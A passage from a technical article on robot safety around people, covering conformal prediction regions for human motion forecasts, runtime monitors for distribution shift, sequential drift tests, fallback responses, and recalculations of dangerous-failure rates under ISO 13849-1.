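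The limit on h also does not account for braking. With the published settings, an arm whose h is 1 centimetre below zero is still allowed to close the gap at 1.25 metres per second. To stay within the limit from there, it would have to brake at about 156 metres per second squared, around 50 times the rate in the earlier stopping example. Looking a second ahead lets the arm react sooner, but the method does not check whether the arm can stop, whereas SARA shield does so in every cycle.

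The network's uncertainty estimates were accurate for ordinary errors and too low for rare ones. Its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the true hand position in 90.7%, 94.3% and 97.6% of cases. At the 99% level, misses were 2.4 times as common as they should have been.

In the test with a person, the arm came more than 10 millimetres too close an average of 2 times per run, compared with 34 times for a controller with a forecast but no uncertainty margin and 94 times for one without a forecast. These results come from only three runs with one operator, who repeated a prescribed upward movement while an infrared sensor on the desk tracked the hand.

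A designer could combine the approaches by using the radius of a conformal sphere as the margin, removing the cap, and no longer allowing the controller to break the condition. The controller would then sometimes have no acceptable command, for example when a worker lunges at the arm. In those cases it would need a braking manoeuvre that has already passed a test, like the shield's.

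## Detecting distribution shift in operation and responding to it

A conformal region can be relied on to protect a person only while the robot's inputs resemble the calibration data. If a lens fogs up or a worker starts a task that was not in that data, the network still returns a complete forecast, with no sign that the inputs have changed. A runtime monitor has to detect the change early enough for the robot to react.

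Most monitors compute a score for each new input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements, defines the detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier but causes more false alarms. The paper averages the detection time only over the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor can have a short average delay and still miss most failures. A safety report therefore needs both the average delay and the share of failures missed.

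According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a monitor has to detect both single out-of-distribution inputs and distribution shifts. If a glove appears for one second, the monitor can react within a frame or two. Dust that settles on a lens over several weeks takes dozens or hundreds of images to detect, because each image may look ordinary.

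### What a monitor can watch

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sorted monitors by what they observe and tested one of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and tilt were within the limits of a normal approach. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, the amount of detail) and edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training data. The model monitor recorded the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and rejected images that produced values outside that range.

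The network made a mistake on about 20% of the 2,212 simulated test images. The table converts the published results into two shares.

| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the network's mistakes rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating domain | 21% | 23% |
| Input | 19% | 20% |
| Model | 11% | 20% |
| All together | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected a given share of images at random would, on average, catch the same share of mistakes. The operating-domain and input monitors were hardly better than this on the test, and the model monitor was about twice as good. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three complement each other, since the gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. They also conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

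A second test used damaged images. With strong noise, the network failed on 82% of them. The model monitor caught only 6% of these failures, probably because the noise had also distorted the values it checks. The input monitor caught all of them, but only by rejecting every image. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the input monitor caught about one failure in six.

For a robot cell, an operating-domain monitor could use a light sensor, a laser scanner that counts people, and fixed marks on the bench that should always appear at the same pixels. If the marks move in the image, the camera has moved. These checks are simple rules, so engineers can verify them like ordinary software. They also detect causes of distribution shift that a score computed from the image may miss, but they cover only the conditions that engineers anticipated.

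### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

To measure the distance to the training data, a team runs the trained network on its training images and stores the values of an inner layer, called features, for each one. During operation, it compares the features of each new image with the stored ones. One method measures the distance to the nearest stored examples. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the distance from the average feature vector μ and allows for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together:

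d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the new feature vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the training features. These scores cost little time, because the network has to compute the features anyway, and they are available within the same frame. They detect changes in appearance that alter the features. If the network represents a hose over a worker's shoulder as an ordinary arm, the features look normal and the score stays low.

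A generative model instead learns which inputs are probable. The extra branch that Bourached and colleagues added to their forecasting network works on this principle. It compresses a movement into a short code, reconstructs the movement from the code, and computes a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

bound = (how well the reconstruction fits) − (how unusual the code is)

A low value suggests an unfamiliar movement. Bourached and colleagues used the branch to improve forecasts, not to raise an alarm, and they note that likelihood has failed as a detector in some simple cases. One likely reason is that simple inputs are easy to reconstruct. If a camera freezes and keeps delivering the same image, the person appears to stand still, which a generative model may rate as highly probable. A check for identical images would catch this immediately.

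An early detector of unfamiliar human movement used disagreement between forecasts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Human Motion Prediction via A Bayesian Neural Network*, ran the same network several times on each movement, switching off random parts each time. The forecasts vary more when the movement is unfamiliar, so the detector uses their variance as its score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the movements in the dataset.

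The network was trained only on walking. The detector rejected 4.8% of new walking sequences, 68% of eating sequences and all sequences of sitting down. Some actors ate while walking, which explains why the detector accepted part of the eating data. Rejecting unfamiliar sequences reduced the average error of 0.4-second forecasts for eating from 86 to 48 millimetres. However, repeating the last pose gave an error of 53 millimetres over all the eating sequences, so the network was barely useful for this action even after the detector had discarded two thirds of its forecasts. The test was also easy, because sitting down has almost nothing in common with walking.

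Thumm and colleagues use a score that needs only one trained network. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, start from the fact that training data determine some combinations of a network's parameters and leave others almost free. If the output for a new input depends strongly on the free combinations, another network that fits the training data equally well might have given a different output. The score is

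score = ‖J‖² − ‖JU‖²

where J contains the gradients, which describe how much each output changes with each parameter, and U contains the directions that the training data determine most firmly. Suppose a network has two parameters and training determines only the first. For an input with gradients (5, 0), the score is 25 − 25 = 0. For an input with gradients (3, 4), it is 25 − 9 = 16.

A real network has millions of parameters, so storing several hundred directions, each with one number per parameter, would take too much memory. Miani and colleagues find the directions with the Lanczos algorithm, which never stores the full matrix, and compress each one by "sketching" it into a much shorter list of numbers that nearly preserves vector lengths.

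Scoring takes longer as the number of outputs grows. A forecast of 13 joints at 10 time points has 390 coordinates, so Thumm and colleagues add a random layer that reduces each network's outputs to 8 numbers before scoring. This saves time but makes detection somewhat worse. The scores for the image and the movement history are both available before the robot uses the forecast. Neither measures the forecast's error, and a network can be wrong about an input that its training data seemed to cover.

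### What easy test cases prove

Researchers usually rate scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Thumm and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9976 for the image score, with pictures of tigers as the unfamiliar inputs, and 0.9858 for the motion score, with movement histories whose poses they had shuffled. These results show that the software works and that compressing the outputs to 8 numbers did not ruin the scores. But a tiger differs from an actor in a studio in almost every respect, including the background, and shuffled poses make the body jump from place to place every 40 milliseconds, which a simple speed limit would also catch.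 Neither test covers subtler changes, such as a worker wearing gloves or kneeling behind a trolley.

Miani and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the AUROC of their score for several networks.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | Food | 0.95 |
| Items of clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.94 |
| Photos of ten kinds of object | House numbers | 0.76 |
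| Faces | Kinds of face left out of training | 0.72 |
| Photos of ten kinds of object | The same photos with damage such as blur | 0.57 |
| Photos of ten kinds of object | Photos of a hundred other kinds | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits | Items of clothing | 0.26 |

The score easily separated faces from food, but it was close to chance for damaged photos, which resemble factory images taken through a dirty lens or in poor light. In the last row, the unfamiliar images scored as more familiar than the real ones. A team would learn much more by repeating the tiger test with blurred and partly covered images of people.

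A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold the robot uses, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. In the extreme case, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9858 could miss every unfamiliar input at thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1.4%, or about 1,260 false alarms an hour at 25 frames per second, and catch them all above that rate. The share of unfamiliar inputs caught at the chosen false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than the AUROC.

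The most relevant test is whether the monitor removes the forecasts that could lead to injury. On their Human3.6M test data, Thumm and colleagues counted 436 forecasts in which at least one joint fell outside its region, and their monitor removed 2 of them. They report using a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 10% in their tests. Rejecting forecasts at random at that rate would have removed about 44, though the actual rejection rate in this comparison may have been lower. The test data came from the same studio as the training data, so most of these failures were probably ordinary forecasting errors on familiar inputs, which this kind of score can't detect. A team therefore can't count on the monitor to reduce the failure rate in normal operation, though it might still detect a fogged lens.

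### Plausibility checks

A plausibility check tests an estimated pose against facts about bodies and cameras, without using the training data. It takes almost no computing time and works on a single frame.

Bone length is the simplest example. The distance between a worker's elbow and wrist should stay nearly constant, so the software can measure it during the first minute and reject later poses in which it differs by more than, say, 15%. This catches a wrist that the estimator has placed on the edge of the table, but it misses errors that preserve the length. If the forearm is 25 centimetres long, the estimated wrist can be anywhere on a sphere of that radius around the elbow, up to 50 centimetres from the true position, and still pass. The check also misses a constant error, such as a forearm that looks too short in every frame, if the software measured the wrong length at the start.

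A depth check rejects positions at an implausible distance from the camera. In a trial with a real robot arm, Thumm and colleagues rejected 3D poses whose depth differed from the median depth by more than 0.8 metres. This catches errors that occur when the camera measures the wall behind a thin wrist. The limit has to be wide because people stretch out their arms, so the check misses smaller errors, such as when the camera measures a gripper that covers the hand.

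With two cameras, the software can test whether their views agree. The lines from the two cameras to a joint should nearly meet, and a large gap between them means that the software has located the joint wrongly in at least one image or that a camera has moved. But an image error parallel to the line between the cameras leaves no gap. If two cameras with typical lenses are side by side, half a metre apart, and a wrist is 3 metres away, placing the wrist 10 pixels too far to one side in one image can move its calculated position about 19 centimetres away from the cameras, and the two lines still meet. A third camera above or below the others would expose the error. More cameras do not help if an apron covers the hip in every view and the network makes the same wrong guess for each.

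When the system detects no person in an image, it has no pose to test and needs a different check. Thumm and colleagues assume that exactly one person is always present, so they treat an image without a person as unfamiliar. In a cell where people come and go, this rule would raise an alarm whenever the cell is empty. With a laser scanner, the robot could follow a narrower rule and stop when the scanner detects an object that matches no person in the images.

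### Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened

A monitor can also check the forecasts themselves. The software stores each forecast, measures its distance from the pose estimated from the camera images 0.4 seconds later, and converts that distance into the score used for calibration. If recent scores are clearly higher than the calibration scores, the prediction regions have become too small. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies this principle to robot control and treats a rising conformal quantile of the prediction error as a signal that the data have shifted.

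This method can detect poor forecasts whatever their cause, including when a movement looks familiar but continues in an unexpected way. It also measures the size of the error, which scores on the input don't. But it misses errors that appear in both the forecast and the later camera pose, as the comparison with motion capture showed.

The main weakness of checking forecasts against observed movement is delay. A forecast 0.4 seconds ahead can be checked only after 0.4 seconds, and in the earlier stopping example the lunging worker and the robot had already collided by then. The check can therefore warn only about later forecasts. Checking the forecast for the next frame reduces the wait to 40 milliseconds, but over that interval the camera's jitter can be larger than the forecast error.

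A team should watch the typical scores as well as the misses. At a target of 1 miss in 10,000, one joint normally produces about nine misses an hour, usually in bursts, so a doubling is hard to notice. But the median of that hour's 90,000 scores moves visibly when errors grow.

### Tests for slow drift

When a camera mount loosens over several weeks, each measurement may still be within its normal range. A sequential test detects such a drift by adding up small pieces of evidence. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954:

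S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the latest measurement, m is a value slightly above the normal average, and h is the alarm limit. Suppose two cameras normally disagree by 8 millimetres on average, with m = 10 and h = 30. In normal operation, the sum usually falls by about 2 per measurement and stays near zero. If the mount loosens and the average disagreement rises to 13 millimetres, a single reading of 13 would not be remarkable, but the sum grows by about 3 each time and exceeds the limit after about 11 measurements.

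Choosing m and h well requires knowing how the measurements vary before and after the change. A conformal martingale needs no such model. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a gambler who bets that the data have changed:

1. The software compares each new score with a set of reference scores and computes a p-value, the share of scores that are at least as high as the new one. If nothing has changed, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
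2. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on low p-values, which mean unusually high scores. In the simplest version, each p-value multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and one of 0.9 by 0.6.
3. The software raises an alarm when the stake reaches a limit, such as 100.

If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler can't expect to win. Ville's 1939 inequality limits the probability of ever reaching 100 times the initial stake in that case to 1 in 100, however long the robot runs. If the data change and every p-value is about 0.1, the stake exceeds 100 times its initial value after 14 scores.

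This simple bet takes much longer to detect a late change. Although the average multiplier is 1, the typical stake shrinks by about 4% per score when nothing is wrong, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. After 1,000 normal scores, the gambler needs about 150 unusual ones to recover and reach the limit. Late changes are the important case because robots usually work normally for a long time before something fails.

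*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves the problem by dividing the initial stake among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each new score. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. In a test where damaged photos followed 8,000 clean ones, the method needed a median of 51 damaged photos to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

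Liu and colleagues also compare each new score only with a fixed reference set. Standard versions keep adding new scores to the reference, so scores from a fogged lens gradually become part of what counts as normal. But a fixed set represents normal conditions imperfectly, and the gambler can profit from the mismatch, so Liu and colleagues charge a fee on every bet. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence in the reference, the fee prevents the test from detecting any change that moves the average p-value by less than 0.043. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a fixed set without a proof that the bound on false alarms holds, and therefore checks the false-alarm rate on 50 streams of normal data. Even if none of the 50 streams raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

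These guarantees also assume that successive scores are exchangeable, but scores from successive video frames are not. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), which presents a warning method for robots with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, leaves correlated data to future work. If a team uses one score from each 2.4-second piece of movement, as it does for calibration, collecting 51 scores takes about two minutes and collecting 245 takes almost ten. Sequential tests are therefore suited to maintenance problems but are too slow to protect people from a sudden failure.

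A sequential test can limit false alarms by capping the probability of ever raising one or by setting the average time until the first one, called the average run length. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) recommends the first method when false alarms have unacceptable consequences and the second when an occasional one is tolerable. A robot that runs for years can usually tolerate one needless inspection every few months. The first method also detects changes more slowly the longer the test has run. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this method, even the best possible detector has a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

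A drift alarm does not mean the drift is harmful. When a new worker starts, the image scores may change while the forecasts remain good. Prinster and colleagues run one test on the inputs alone and another that also includes the prediction errors. If only the inputs have changed and the system can adapt to them, no alarm is necessary. If the errors rise while the inputs look the same, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. For a robot, this could happen when a new work procedure changes where a familiar reach ends.

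### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold for single frames, a team records ordinary work by people who are not in the training data, because scores on training data are usually too low. It then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at the corresponding percentile of the scores from these recordings. For a rate of 10%, this is the 90th percentile.

The false alarm rate has to be set with the number of frames in mind. At 25 frames per second, a rate of 10% means about 2.5 false alarms per second, or 9,000 an hour, and a rate of 1% still means 900 an hour. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of 1 in 720,000, and a team is unlikely to have enough data to estimate a rate that low. A monitor that scores single frames therefore needs either a response mild enough to happen constantly or a rule that combines several frames.

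Requiring three high scores in a row would reduce 9,000 false alarms an hour to about 80 if the scores were independent. In practice the reduction is smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms come in groups. The requirement would also delay each true alarm by two frames, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 16 centimetres.

The same dependence affects the movement history. Thumm and colleagues forecast from 50 poses, and in the simplest design, one rejected pose makes the history unusable until that pose has left the 50-frame window. With independent false alarms at a rate of 5%, the probability that all 50 poses are accepted is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so the robot would lose 92.3% of its forecasts. At the 10% rate of their tests, it would lose 99.5%. On Human3.6M, the simplest design lost only 16.57% of the histories, so the alarms must have been strongly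 grouped. Grouping keeps the robot working more of the time, but it also means that some people or poses probably trigger most of the alarms. The team should find out which, because the robot will repeatedly slow down or stop near those people.

The false-alarm rate describes only ordinary inputs, so the team also needs recordings with deliberate faults, such as a covered lens, dim light, loose clothing or a displaced camera, to measure how much the monitor misses. For each fault, it should count the forecasts that pass the monitor with an error larger than the robot's clearance. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows why the range of faults matters. Its warning system stayed close to its 5% target miss rate when the mix of failures changed, as long as the collected data included each type. When the data omitted one type, misses rose sharply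 as that type became more common.

A runtime check can also allow for some distribution shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) forecasts a robot's movement and checks the forecast against formal rules, with a guarantee that holds as long as the shift stays within a bound chosen in advance. Such a bound is hard to justify for human movement. The tests used a simulated robot arm.

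### The time a check takes

In the system by Thumm and colleagues, computing the monitor's image score alone takes 36 milliseconds, twice as long as finding the joints and forecasting together. The whole pipeline takes a median of 66 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so a computer that runs all steps one after another can process only about 15 of the 25 images per second.

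One remedy is to run the image score on a second processor while the first finds the joints and forecasts. The forecast would then be ready about 18 milliseconds before the score. The robot could use the forecast at once and switch to its stored braking manoeuvre if the image fails the check, but this exposes the person to an unchecked forecast for the time a hand takes to move 4 centimetres. Another remedy is to score every second image, which delays some alarms by a frame. Thumm and colleagues name real-time guarantees as future work. A safety function needs these guarantees because the robot must have a defined response when a result does not arrive on time.

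### Choosing a response

An alarm indicates only that something has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package, deliberately separates the response from the test. For an industrial robot, the useful responses are to slow down, stop, return to the worst-case motion model or continue briefly on the last trusted forecast. Which of these is safe depends on what reliable information the robot still has.

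| Alarm | What the robot still knows | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar movement in clear images | Where the person is now | Worst-case model around the current pose |
| Unfamiliar image for a frame or two | Where the person was forecast to be | Continue briefly, then stop |
| Cameras disagree about one joint | Positions of the other joints | Larger region around that joint, or slow down |
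| No person in the image, but an object in the scanner's field | Only that something is there | Stop |
| Slow drift | Roughly where the person is, with growing error | Stop using forecasts, rely on the scanner and call a technician |

Slowing down works because a slower robot stops in less time and distance. In the earlier example, the robot moved at 1 metre per second and needed a separation distance of 1.05 metres. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same reaction time and brakes, it stops in 0.175 seconds instead of 0.4. In that time the person can approach by 0.28 metres instead of 0.64, and the required distance falls to about 0.47 metres. The robot still has to measure that distance with a sensor that the fault has not affected.

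Stopping needs the least information, so it is the usual last resort when nobody is touching the robot, but in dressing or walking support a stop can be dangerous. A robot that stops needs a rule for restarting. After a brief disturbance, it can resume when several frames in a row look normal, and a resume threshold slightly below the alarm threshold keeps it from switching back and forth between stopping and moving. After a drift alarm, it should not resume on its own, because the cause will still be there.

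If the forecast is used for safety, the monitor and the switch to the fallback are also part of the safety function, because a missed alarm leaves the person unprotected. The monitor mainly saves time if the forecast is used only for planning.

### Continuing on an earlier forecast

Thumm and colleagues designed their response to brief disturbances to avoid interrupting the robot. For each new image, their algorithm follows these steps:

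1. It scores the image from the first camera.
2. If the score is low, it adds the new pose to the history. If the score is high, it discards the pose and adds the pose that the current forecast had predicted for this moment.
3. It makes a new forecast from the 50 poses in the history and calculates the motion score.
4. It accepts the new forecast only if the motion score is low and the last three poses all came from images.
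5. Otherwise, it keeps the previous forecast, removes the time step that has just passed and leaves the last place empty.
6. It draws regions around the forecast joints and passes them to the shield.

Suppose the worker's sleeve covers the lens during frames 101 to 104. The algorithm fills the four missing poses from the forecast made at frame 100, which covers frames 101 to 110. Frames 105 and 106 are clear, and at frame 107 the algorithm accepts a new forecast because it has three clear poses. At frame 106, the old forecast covers only the next 0.16 seconds. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the radius of the last sphere has to grow at 2 metres per second for the remaining 0.24 seconds, which adds 48 centimetres. This makes the robot more cautious as the forecast runs out. After ten rejected images in a row, the shield has no forecast left to check, and the robot should complete its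 stored braking manoeuvre.

The requirement of three clear poses keeps the network from forecasting indefinitely from its own forecasts, but those forecasts can still make up most of the history. If three clear images alternate with ten rejected ones, fewer than a quarter of the poses in the history come from images. The image score also covers only the first camera, so dirt on the second lens affects the calculated positions without raising this alarm.

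On Human3.6M, the algorithm reduced the share of unusable histories by 24%, from 16.57% to 12.63%. Thumm and colleagues describe this as fewer interruptions in real-world operation, but the figure comes from the recorded dataset. The share of time steps with a valid new forecast rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, so about a quarter still had none.

The average error rose by 1.9%, from 54.1 to 55.2 millimetres. This increase is averaged over all forecasts, most of which were the same in both versions. If the averages include only accepted forecasts, the additional accepted forecasts, which follow a disturbance, had an average error of about 67 millimetres, 23% more than the rest.

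The conformal guarantee does not cover the reused forecasts, because the calibration data contained only histories from images, while a history after a disturbance contains the network's own forecasts. The guarantee also holds only on average over all moments, whereas the algorithm reuses forecasts just after something unusual has happened. Thumm and colleagues argue that an earlier forecast is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than a pose from an unfamiliar image.

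That argument is reasonable for a disturbed image, but much weaker for an unfamiliar movement. If a worker stumbles towards the robot in clear view of the cameras, the motion score rises, and the algorithm rejects the new forecast and keeps one from before the stumble. The robot has an accurate current pose but uses it only to extend the history. At 2 metres per second, the worker moves 0.4 metres in 0.2 seconds, which is more than the 0.28-metre median radius of the regions. A safer design would reuse the old forecast after rejecting an image, but draw the worst-case region around the current pose after rejecting a movement.

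## Estimating the rate of dangerous failure

Conformal regions sometimes fail to contain the person, and monitors sometimes fail to detect the change that caused this. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines performance levels, grades a safety function partly by its PFH_D, the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves people unprotected. Performance level d requires, among other things, a PFH_D from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

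Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failure for ordinary machine parts from test data. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* lists the inputs for a contactor, the switch that cuts power to the motors, including its B10 life (the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of such parts have failed) and the fraction of failures that are dangerous. If a tenth of the contactors have failed dangerously after 2 million cycles and each switches 40,000 times a year, the mean time to dangerous failure is 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 40,000) = 500 years, which is a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

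This works because contactors wear out in much the same way in every factory. A neural network instead fails whenever it receives an input it handles badly, so its failure rate depends on how often a particular workplace produces such inputs.

### Why testing alone is impractical

The direct approach is to run the robot and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a team has to run the robot until this probability falls to 5% for a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶:

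T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3,000,000 hours, or 342 years

A hundred identical robots running day and night would need 3.4 years to accumulate about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network would mean starting the test again. The team would also need to measure the person's position independently, because otherwise it would not notice when the predicted region misses a hand but the robot doesn't touch the person.

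Developers of automated cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* how many labelled images it would take to prove that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. Even under their most lenient assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost about a third of Germany's yearly economic output.

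### Splitting the rate into factors

Thumm and colleagues avoid the long test by estimating three factors separately:

PFH_D = n × P(F) × P(C | F)

- n is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 at the shield's 250 checks a second.
- P(F) is the probability that a forecast fails, meaning that at least one joint is outside its region at some point in the forecast. For the regions with a separate threshold for each joint and time, the value is 0.013.
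- P(C | F) is the probability that a failed forecast leads to a contact from which the shield does not protect the person. To estimate it, the team placed the recorded person around a simulated robot 2.65 × 10¹¹ times and found 4 such contacts.

The first two factors give 900,000 × 0.013 = 11,700 checks with a failed forecast every hour, or about three a second. The third factor therefore has to reduce the rate by ten orders of magnitude. Some reduction is plausible because most failures are harmless. A failure is dangerous only if the missed joint is near the arm, the arm is moving towards it, and the shield has not already started to brake for another reason. But an estimate of a probability this small depends heavily on how the simulation placed the person and moved the robot.

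Multiplying by 900,000 does not require the checks to be independent, because the expected number of harmful checks is the sum of their probabilities even if failures come in groups. The result may overstate the number of accidents, because about ten successive checks use the same forecast and one accident can include several harmful checks.

### Upper limits from a few events

Four contacts in 2.65 × 10¹¹ placements suggest a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but a second simulation might by chance produce two contacts or eight. A Clopper-Pearson limit allows for this. After k events in N trials, it is the probability p at which k or fewer events would be just unlikely enough to rule out. It solves

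Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N−i) = α

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N and α is the accepted probability that the limit is too low. With no events, the limit is about −ln(α) / N, the same rule as in the test-hours calculation.

For four events and α = 5%, the limit is 9.2 events. Thumm and colleagues use a much stricter limit of about 21.5 events, which corresponds to an α of roughly 1 in 200,000. The third factor is then 21.5 / (2.65 × 10¹¹) = 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, more than five times the simple estimate.

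The formula requires independent trials, but successive forecasts overlap too much to be independent, as in the calibration data. Gottschalk and colleagues deal with a similar problem by counting a new image only after the car has moved 1 to 10 metres. For a robot, a cautious correction is to count separate pieces of movement instead of forecasts.

The correction can raise the limit considerably. In a hypothetical 27-minute test, 1% of the 40,500 forecasts fail. If the forecasts were independent, the upper limit at an α of 1 in 200,000 would be 1.2%. But the recording contains only 675 separate 2.4-second pieces, and if 7 of those fail, the limit is about 4%. An increase of that size in P(F) would move the published result out of the range for level d.

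Simulating more placements reduces the uncertainty about where the person stands relative to the arm, but not about how people move, because every placement reuses the movements of one test person. If all four contacts came from the same sudden reach, one more such reach in the recordings might have doubled the count.

### Recalculating the published results

With the upper limits, the calculation for the separately calibrated regions is

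900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The table shows the same calculation for all four kinds of region that Thumm and colleagues compared. The last column is based only on the PFH_D, although a performance level also has requirements for the design of the control system.

| Region | Published PFH_D | Recalculated PFH_D | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case model | 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
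| One threshold for all joints and times | 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.92 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Separate threshold for each joint and time | 9.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.49 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| No calibration | 1.61 × 10⁻² | 1.55 × 10⁻² | none |

Two rows can be reproduced exactly. Rounding could explain the 4% difference in the last row, but not the 36% difference for the worst-case model. The paper doesn't explain that difference, so one of the printed numbers may be wrong. Both values are in the range for level d, so the discrepancy doesn't change the comparison, but an assessor should ask for the underlying counts.

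The PFH_D for the single threshold is consistent with a simulation that had no contacts, for which the limit corresponds to 12.2 events. In that case, the PFH_D depends on the number of placements, and a longer simulation without contacts would lower it.

The estimated rate for the much smaller, separately calibrated regions is only 5% below the limit for level d, so a slight underestimate of any factor would put the true rate above it.

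The regions in the uncalibrated row are too small. Joints were outside them about 42 times as often as with separate thresholds, but the PFH_D was 17,000 times as high. The PFH_D rose more because smaller regions also miss the person by larger distances and let the arm come closer, so each miss is more likely to end in contact.

### Changing the assumptions

In the simulation, the person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, or 4% of the time. That may be realistic for a worker who occasionally walks past the robot. In a handover cell, or at a small shared bench like the one in the CHICO recordings, a person could easily spend 23 minutes an hour in the robot's path. If the risk grows in proportion, the PFH_D rises tenfold to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, within the range for level b.

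The next table shows how this and other changes, applied one at a time, affect the result of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The changes are illustrative, except for the last, which uses the published result for uncalibrated regions.

| Changed assumption | Multiplier | PFH_D | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% confidence for the contact factor | 0.43 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| The ten checks that share a forecast count as one | 0.1 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
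| Person in the robot's path 23 minutes an hour | 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| Person in the robot's path all the time | 26 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | a |
| Forecasts fail 50 times as often for one worker in ten | 5.9 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | b |
| Regions about half as wide, without calibration | 17,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | none |

Some changes lower the rate, so the published value is not simply too optimistic. But they lower it at most tenfold, whereas the largest increase is more than a thousand times bigger.

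Exposure raises a further problem because the standard already accounts for it when setting the required level. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif illustrate this in *KoARob* with a robot that hands parcels to a worker. They rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether people can avoid it. A robot that leaves its workspace could cause serious injury and would be hard to avoid, but exposure is rare, so the required level is d. With frequent exposure, it would be e.

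A team that uses rare exposure to justify level d and then multiplies the failure rate by the same rare exposure counts it twice. The standard's PFH_D is the rate at which the safety function fails, whether or not anyone is near the robot. The figure by Thumm and colleagues is closer to a rate of contact. The row that assumes the person is always in the robot's path leaves out the reduction for exposure, and its result is in the range for level a. Under the strictest interpretation, every failed region would count as a dangerous failure, and there would be thousands an hour.

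Correlated failures also make the third factor, the probability of contact, less reliable. The actors in Human3.6M could not see the robot, so their sudden movements are unrelated to the arm's position in the simulation. In a real cell, a worker may lunge towards the arm because it has just dropped a part. The forecast then fails as the worker approaches the robot, when contact is more likely than for a randomly placed person.

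Unfamiliar people can increase both factors. If the network's prediction errors were twice as large for a worker as for the test person, and its uncertainty did not increase, the regions would be only half as wide relative to the errors. The comparison with the uncalibrated regions suggests the dangerous failure rate could then rise far more than the number of misses.

The calculation also leaves out movements faster than 2 metres per second, which the team removed from the test data. If a worker makes one such movement near the arm every hour, keeping the robot below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour requires that fewer than one in a million of these movements end in contact.

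### Contact after a correct forecast

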